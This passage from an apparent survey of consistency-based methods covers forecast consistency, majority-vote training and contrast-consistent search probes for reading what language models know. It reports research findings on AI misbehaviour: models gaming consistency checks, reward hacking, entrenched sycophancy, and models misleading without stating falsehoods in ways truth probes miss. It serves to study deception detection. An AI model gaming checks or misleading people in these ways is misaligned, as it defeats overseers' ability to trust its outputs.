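Even if more consistent models are more accurate, making a model more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Without any training, Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with corrected ones that satisfied a chosen relation more closely. The forecasts became more consistent on that relation, but not reliably on others, and they did not become reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to game them. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies both the negation and paraphrase checks.

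Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Yuan and colleagues separated the two goals more carefully. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast a question and several related ones, then fine-tuned a smaller model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revise the numbers. The training rewarded consistency, staying close to the original forecasts, and accuracy on questions with known outcomes. The table shows how several versions changed the original forecasts on 1,587 later questions. For a set of outcomes where exactly one must occur, inconsistency is the gap between their total probability and 1.

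| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the original forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the reward for consistency did not reduce accuracy. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the accuracy gain but hardly any of the consistency gain, and GPT-5.1 became perfectly consistent while its forecasts got worse. The accuracy gain seems to have come from the evidence in the reasoning and from training on known outcomes, both of which are missing for questions nobody can grade. Training on outcomes does not guarantee consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced a small model's overall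 violations by 15%, but negation violations rose by 46%.

Other training methods reward a different kind of consistency. The model answers the same question many times and gets a reward for matching the majority. This works if the most common answer is usually right. But suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over three answers is then right only 35% of the time, and a vote over 101 answers is right about 2% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such votes pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

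Reasoning may make agreement between answers weaker evidence of correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of otherwise identical models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) reports that majority-vote training improved only models that already specialised in mathematics. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. The method did help a small Llama model after the researchers trained it on correct, worked-out reasoning, but that earlier training again required problems with known answers.

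Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. One method trains a model to have the same activations with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. It cut reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, by 55 percentage points on average. But it raised sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, by 19 points.

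Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each behaviour was before training. The reward-hacking outputs varied widely, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which training for consistency could reinforce. Training models on their own outputs without selecting for consistency also reduced reward hacking but did not increase sycophancy. In Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

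## How does contrast-consistent search work, and what did it find?

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022. It applies the negation check from the previous section to a model's activations instead of its answers. CCS searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite readings, in the hope that this direction tracks truth even when the model's answers are wrong.

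### From questions to centred activations

CCS starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For a film review, the two endings could be "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs the model on each text separately and records the activation φ(x) at the last token, usually in the last layer.

The activations in a pair differ partly because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the endings, Burns and colleagues compute the average activation μ⁺ of all the "Yes" texts and the average μ⁻ of all the "No" texts. They then subtract from each activation the average of its own half:

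φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This subtraction works well only if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. Suppose that, along some direction, true texts score +1 and false ones −1. If "Yes" is always right, the "Yes" texts average +1, and subtracting that average leaves each at 0. The "No" texts also end up at 0, so the difference between true and false disappears. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8. For a question whose answer is "Yes", the two scores shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2, and a little noise can reverse their order.

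Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires knowing the right answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that without balancing, performance fell considerably once the split between the two answers reached 20 to 80 on film reviews, and 10 to 90 on a test of whether one text implies another. Some safety questions are likely to be much less balanced than that. If we ask whether each of a model's plans would be catastrophic, the answer should nearly always be "no".

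The same arithmetic can fail to remove an unwanted feature. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, imagines a feature that records whether a text ends in "Yes" but is wrong in a small share of cases. After the subtraction, its sign still indicates the ending in most cases, and it takes opposite values on most pairs, as a truth feature should. Burns replied that the method did not seem to find such features in practice.

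### The two losses

The next step fits a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant that shifts all the scores. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for the two texts in a pair. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

- Consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- Confidence loss: min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. The table shows both losses for several pairs of outputs.

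| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe can reduce either loss alone to zero by giving every text the same output, which makes it useless for distinguishing between statements. Always outputting 0.5 makes the consistency loss zero, and always outputting 0 makes the confidence loss zero. Adding the losses penalises both probes. The lowest total loss a probe can get with a constant output is 0.20, when that output is 0.4, so a useful probe should score well below 0.20.

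The formula is also biased towards low outputs. Outputs of 1 and 1 are as inconsistent as outputs of 0 and 0, but their total loss is 2 instead of 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by treating probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which needs no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

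p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

### Which side is true?

At this point the answer could just as well be "No". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, so the answer reverses while both losses stay the same.

Burns and colleagues used test labels to choose the better sign, but their appendix also proposes a way to choose it without labels. The method starts with two statements that the probe puts in different groups. If the groups are the true and the false statements, exactly one of the two is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts this combined statement in must then be the false one. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which provides a second check. Both checks require the model to represent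 whether such combinations are true.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised, but using labels is still convenient. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported output from language models, uses its training labels to choose the sign for CCS.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, meaning the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, they calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They also trained a supervised probe on the same activations to estimate how accurate a linear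 probe could be with labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. The average leaves out the sixth, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. The principal-component column shows results for a simpler method, explained below.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
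| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

On average, CCS beat the model's own calibrated answers by 4 points without using them, though more than half of that gain came from T5. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. But it scored 12.5 points below the supervised probe, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find.

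To test whether probes reached such scores by exploiting some peculiarity of a dataset, Burns and colleagues trained them on one dataset and applied them to others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same task. The direction therefore reflects something the tasks share, which could be truth or what a typical person would answer.

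Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe only recovers what the model was about to output. They gave a version of DeBERTa a prompt that put the answer in the middle of the text, so that the outputs at the last token were not very informative. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method that used those outputs.

### The misleading prefix

CCS is meant to work even when a model's answers are false. As a first test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context might then answer the next question wrongly too. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

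This is weaker evidence than it looks. As Huben points out, the prefix substantially reduced zero-shot accuracy in only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, so the other five hardly tested the method. Burns and colleagues also found similar results when the prefix contained correct answers, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. CCS was robust on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which produces the answer.

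Huben's more basic objection is that the scores measure agreement with correct answers, not with what the model believes. A method that perfectly reported a model's beliefs would lose points for every mistaken one. On simple questions, the model's beliefs may differ little from the correct answers, but nobody has checked whether the two match on questions about the model's own plans.

### How much do the contrast pairs contribute?

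Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method without a consistency loss. For each pair, it computes the difference d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), which cancels whatever the two activations share. It then finds the direction w along which these differences vary most (the top principal component) and sorts the questions by the sign of w·d. The sign of w is again arbitrary. This method averaged 70.1%, about a point less than CCS. A variant that looks for a direction splitting the differences into two tight clusters averaged 70.2%.

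Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, attributes almost all of CCS's performance to the contrast pairs. Using slightly lower figures for the two variants, Emmons calculates that they reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. If two texts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, truth is likely to be the main difference between their activations, and standard methods can find it.

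This does not mean that consistency is irrelevant. Let u and v be the readings of the two texts along w. Since both halves have an average of zero, the variance that the simpler method maximises is

average of (u − v)² = average of u² + average of v² − 2 × average of uv

The squared terms reward readings far from zero, much like the confidence loss, and the last term rewards readings with opposite signs, much like the consistency loss. A pair with readings 1 and −1 contributes 4, a pair with 1 and 1 contributes 0, and a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only 0.04. Emmons, who credits the researcher Nora Belrose with this decomposition, argues that the simpler method therefore encodes both requirements implicitly. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods give the same answer more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

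*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that CCS also classifies by the difference between the activations. The average p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Because σ is an increasing function, this is equivalent to θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0, and b cancels out. The two outputs need not be accurate individually, since p⁺ = 0.52 and p⁻ = 0.51 give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01.

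For this reason, Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities. On one question-answering dataset, a probe on UnifiedQA's decoder was right 97.8% of the time. A probe on the encoder produced outputs that looked much more confident, but it was right only 52.3% of the time.

Fry and colleagues then replaced the CCS loss with one that rewards a large difference between the two readings and a small sum, balanced by a parameter λ. Across five datasets and four sets of activations, their method averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for the top principal component, 63.9% for random directions and 86.7% for supervised probes. But they used labels to choose λ, which gave their method an advantage over CCS.

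The loss matters more in other settings. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared the methods on Llama-2-7b. When they read the activation at the answer, the top principal component did about as well as CCS on most datasets. At the full stop after the answer, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically reached 92% to 99%. A later principal component still separated true from false with at least 92% accuracy on those datasets, which shows that truth was still represented there but was no longer what varied most between the two texts.

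Schouten and Bloem also removed each loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, training without the consistency loss still gave 81% to 100%, but training without the confidence loss gave only 60% to 70%. Using other means to block the solution where every output is 0.5 did not restore performance, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that solution. Schouten and Bloem show that it steers the search towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every reading is close to zero, so any two readings add up to nearly zero, which is enough to make the consistency loss small.

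A proposed alternative to CCS is to look for directions where the sum of the two readings is small relative to how much the readings vary. This has an exact solution, which removes the dependence on a random starting point, and it ranks all the directions by how well they meet the condition. The ranking helped explain why CCS fails on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The top direction there tracked whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The next direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The contrast pairs differed in both pleasantness and truth, and truth was the less prominent difference.

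### One direction or many?

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested how many truth-like directions the search could find in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger trained one probe, then a second with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a probe trained on all the datasets together scored 92%, and the next one scored 91%.

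Roger concludes that at least 20 directions could be the one that represents the model's beliefs. Burns replied that these directions may all classify statements in much the same way. Suppose that every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). The three coordinate directions are orthogonal, but each separates true from false perfectly, so they never disagree about a statement. Roger's own results give this reading some support, because removing the single direction between the average true and average false activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

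Two of Roger's other findings are harder to dismiss. Untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the evaluation picks whichever sign scores better, as it does for trained probes. Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, but agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%. Roger also found that trained probes often failed to meet the conditions that define the method. On new questions, their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.20 a probe would get by always outputting 0.4, because they confidently rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Their answers could still be right, since classification depends only on which text gets the higher output.

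More recent work raises doubts about whether a direction represents the same thing throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 runs of CCS on Google's Gemma 3. In 70 of them, the probe classified answers to general factual questions with at least 90% accuracy when no conversation came before the question. After long conversations in which the model played a role, such as one where it came to describe itself as a god, many of these 70 probes did worse than chance even on the general questions. Supervised probes largely kept working on the general questions, although their classifications also reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

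## Does logical consistency single out what the model knows?

The case for contrast-consistent search rests on a short argument:

1. If a model represents whether statements are true, it does so consistently. When it represents a statement as true, it represents the negation as false.
2. Few other features of the activations are consistent in this way.
3. So a feature that passes the consistency test is probably the model's knowledge.

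### How consistent is knowledge?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) expect models' beliefs, like people's, to be imperfectly consistent, and they treat consistency as a matter of degree. A model may also represent truth differently for different kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for statements about cities differed from the one for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. This matters for CCS because it has to use the same direction for both halves of a contrast pair.

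CCS also penalizes uncertain outputs, even when they are consistent. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely can consistently assign 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, but these outputs have a confidence loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001, however unsure the model is. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) concludes that the outputs can at best show which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is.

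The first premise is therefore only an approximation, but a reasonable one. Most of the dispute is about the second.

### Zero loss for any set of answers

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about which probes can do well on the CCS losses. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. According to the first theorem, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a total loss of zero. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it reproduces the rule exactly.

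The rule can be unrelated to truth. For example, h could be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it contains an odd number.

| Question | Letters | p⁺ | p⁻ | Total loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (right) |
| Is Paris in France? | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No (wrong) |
| Is Lyon in Peru? | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes (wrong) |

A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because the logistic function only approaches those values. The second theorem covers this case. Its construction starts with any trained probe and any set of answers you would like it to give. The probe's outputs stay the same where it already gives the desired answer, and every other output p becomes 1 − p.

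For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The original outputs add up to 1.1 and the new ones to 0.9, so both pairs miss the required total of 1 by 0.1 and have a consistency loss of 0.01. The corrected confidence loss, which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, also stays the same. But the averaged estimate falls from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

This works because the losses compare each statement only with its negation, not with statements from other questions, so reversing the answer to one question leaves the losses unchanged. In practice, the questions are linked only because a linear probe has to use the same direction for all of them.

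The theorems leave this restriction out. Perhaps no direction in the activations reveals whether a question has an even number of letters, and even if one does, training may never find it. Farquhar and colleagues say they have proved only that such probes exist. The probe a researcher finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation. They compare this to Locatello and colleagues' result that data alone cannot determine the right disentangled representation. The second premise must therefore be an empirical claim about which consistent features are easy to read from real models, since it can't follow from logic.

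### What the search found instead

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the claim on LLaMA 30b with simple statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. At the last layer, for example, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. About half of the sentences in each group were true, so detecting negation did not help separate true sentences from false ones.

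Subtracting each half's average should have removed this difference. The probes Levinstein and Herrmann report on had a hidden layer, so they could exploit differences that remain after this subtraction, but the two got similar results with other set-ups.

Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments on three models: T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions), and Chinchilla-70B. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and, unlike Burns and colleagues, reported all 50 probes. They also tried two simpler methods on the differences between paired activations, taking the top principal component and using k-means to sort the differences into two clusters.

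In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the extra words were added. The simpler methods now mostly sorted the prompts by their last word, and a substantial share of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

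This is puzzling, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A feature that only records the word would give them the same reading and fail the consistency condition. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest an explanation. Models also seem to represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two things is the case. Suppose that a direction has these readings:

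| | Prompt with "Banana" | Prompt with "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| Text that calls the review positive | +1 | −1 |
| Text that calls the review negative | −1 | +1 |

The two texts in every pair get opposite readings, as CCS requires. Each row averages zero, so subtracting the averages does not remove the feature. A probe that uses this feature will classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

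The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, gave her randomly chosen view of the review, and then asked for the model's opinion. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's view instead of the review's actual sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's sentence and the end of the text used the same word, "positive" or "negative", rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. That feature has exactly the pattern in the table, with Alice's stated view in place of the random word.

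The prompts in the third experiment therefore left out Alice's view of the text being classified. The task was to choose between two topics, and the prompt included worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, refused to answer "company" even when that was right. Half the texts were about companies. On those texts, nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on the other texts. The simpler methods stayed accurate on both kinds of text.

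This result could also mean that the probe tracks truth, because the prompts ended with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. If Alice would name the wrong topic, a prompt saying that she names it is true, so a probe that tracks truth would also predict her answer.

The fourth experiment varied only the wording of the prompt, without adding a distraction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt. It improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed those answers to a fictional Professor Smith.

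Laurito and colleagues repeated this on Mistral-7B with a similar dataset. The top principal component was right 66% of the time with the plain prompt and 79% with either alternative, while CCS rose from 66% to 73% with one alternative and 76% with the other. A probe trained on labels reached 81% with all three prompts. The wording therefore mainly affected how well the unsupervised methods found the answers, and a researcher without labels couldn't have known which wording to use.

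In the fifth experiment, mentioned earlier, CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Farquhar and colleagues infer that the consistency loss adds little, and that future methods with other motivations may fail in similar ways. This is fairly weak evidence, because two methods that both track truth would also tend to fail on the same hard questions, and the principal component method implicitly rewards consistency too.

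The effects also varied between models. When the prompt stated Alice's view, T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla, but T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect only when the view was repeated several times. Implying the view had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker effects in the models they tested. They could not reproduce the third experiment on any of three models, because CCS still chose the right topic. So CCS does not always follow the distraction, but a low loss does not show whether it has.

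### Beliefs of simulated characters

Stricter logical conditions might rule out distractions such as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues are more worried about beliefs that the model represents but does not hold. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Someone who believes that the earth is flat also rejects the claim that it isn't, and would answer the same way if the claim were paraphrased. A model's representation of this person's beliefs can therefore pass every consistency test that the model's own knowledge passes. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator is one example, in which the model represents the human labeller's beliefs.

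Burns accepts that there are other truth-like features but expects them to be few. It is useful for a model to represent what is true and what people would say, but probably not what Bill Gates would say about every question. A researcher could search repeatedly, requiring each new feature to differ from those already found, and then look for the model's knowledge in the list. Even if the list had about a thousand features, ten yes-or-no distinctions would be enough to pick one out.

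Burns suggests separating the model's view from human opinion by using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these questions, a feature that represents human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while one that represents the model's own view should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent many features, and that the beliefs of many groups would be useful for prediction. The disagreement is over whether a model keeps track of many viewpoints at once or only those the prompt calls for. Their experiments do not settle this, because the prompts explicitly introduce Alice.

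Burns's confidence test has its own problems. Astrologers are confident about many questions that scientists can't answer, so confidence does not always indicate knowledge. The test would also need a different kind of probe, because CCS pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1 even when the model is unsure.

Burns concedes that current models may represent only what a person would call true. If so, no experiment on them can show whether a search would find a model's own view rather than human opinion. Farquhar and colleagues are also pessimistic about future models. They think it over 95% likely that CCS will not directly help implement alignment strategies (plans for making AI systems act as intended), and 70% likely that unsupervised consistency methods in general will not.

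### What would count as a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue on philosophical grounds that consistency can't isolate truth. If most people believe a statement, then most people do not believe its negation, so "most people believe this" passes the consistency test as well as "this is true" does.

They extend the argument to mixed properties such as "true and commonly believed", but CCS can rule some of these out. If a statement is true but hardly anyone believes it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property would output 0 for both and have a high loss. Adding such statements to the data would therefore raise that probe's loss, but not the loss of a probe that detects common belief alone.

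Herrmann and Levinstein later added an example that no logical test could exclude, namely being true in some other possible world. The statements that are true in a world where Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo obey all the laws of logic and probability, even though some of them are false in ours.

Labels do not automatically solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on labelled statements about six subjects, then tested them on scientific statements, which were not in the training data. The probes classified 81% to 83% of these correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negated versions. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences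 without "not".

Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle does not believe these forecasts, since he still trades on his original predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use them for its task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong.

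In the later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent readings for negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
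- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Together these standards rule out more than consistency alone does. For instance, the probe that detected negations fails the accuracy standard, and the investor's forecasts fail the use standard. The standards also require labels for only some questions. If a representation is accurate on easy questions and uniform across subjects, there is some reason to trust it on questions nobody can answer.

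These criteria still do not clearly exclude simulated beliefs. A model writing as a well-informed scientist would use the scientist's beliefs, which are mostly accurate, consistent and cover many subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that on questions with settled answers, what is true is also what the scientific community accepts. They also leave open how stable a belief should be over time, which matters because probes on Gemma 3 sometimes gave the opposite result after a long role-play.

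Knowing what a model believes would not be enough to detect every deception, either. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably mislead without stating a falsehood. A perfect truth probe would rate each of those statements as true.

### Attempted repairs

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractions before the search begins. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel the difference between true and false but keep what both texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster similar averages and normalise each cluster separately, subtracting one mean from the activations of its "positive" texts and another from those of its "negative" texts.

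In the earlier table, all the "positive" texts with "Banana" have a reading of +1. Once these prompts form their own cluster, subtracting its average leaves zero, which removes the distraction. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. The results below are for Mistral-7B, in percent.

| Prompt | Method | Usual normalisation | Normalised by cluster | Supervised probe |
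|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated view | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated view | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain wording | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Common misconceptions, plain wording | Top principal component | 66 | 66 | 81 |

The method helps most when the distraction divides the prompts into clear groups. It barely changed the effect of wording, which didn't divide them this way. Laurito and colleagues say it also can't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. They believe this holds in practice but think it needs more study.

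A team at EleutherAI added another logical condition instead. Their method, VINC-S, looks for a direction that gives paraphrases of a statement similar readings. It can also reward negation consistency, high variance and, where labels are available, a large gap between true and false statements. The method combines these goals in a single matrix and uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as the direction, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

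The team tested VINC-S on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S scored 0.648 with its best settings. A simple supervised probe based on the difference of averages scored 0.630, and a combination of variance and negation consistency scored 0.611.

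Paraphrases helped slightly at most, and rewarding negation consistency made the results worse. Rewarding variance helped, although the team had doubted it would, since it has no logical justification. At a layer chosen for its performance on labelled data, almost every combination that included variance worked about equally well. The differences were small, and the probes read activations at a position where the models had not been fine-tuned, so this is not strong evidence against consistency. But EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Newer unsupervised techniques have not solved the problem either, as none did reliably well in the stress tests that Canavan and colleagues ran in 2026.

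*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses logical relations to check a CCS probe after training, not to improve its accuracy. It pairs a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and adds "Yes" and "No" to each. A consistent probe should give similar outputs for agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one. The paper's contradiction index rises when the "Yes" outputs for the two statements are both high or both low. If they are 0.85 and 0.88, and each statement's "Yes" and "No" outputs sum to 1, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 ≈ 0.77. If they are 0.92 and 0.14, it is about 0.20.

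They applied this to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset, every pair consisted of a statement and its negation, but "not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. A probe that detected only the word, like those of Levinstein and Herrmann, would therefore do little better than chance. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two consistency scores by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, whereas the scores differed by 0.03 and 0.07 between negated pairs and freely reworded ones.

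The control is good evidence that the scores depend on what "not" means and not just on the presence of an extra word. But in these pairs the false statement is usually also the offensive one. A model could get excellent scores by representing which statements people find offensive, even if it doesn't represent them as false.

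## Do labels that predict one another come closer to the truth?

The losses in contrast-consistent search do not link the answers to different questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds such a link with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from all the others. ICM uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, and the resulting labels serve as training data for the same model.

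ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. Wen and colleagues assume that such a model already has concepts like mathematical correctness and helpfulness. If so, the labels only have to bring out the right concept, without teaching the model anything new.

### Scoring a set of labels

Each example is a claim that needs the label "True" or "False", such as a maths problem together with a proposed solution. To score a set of labels D, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

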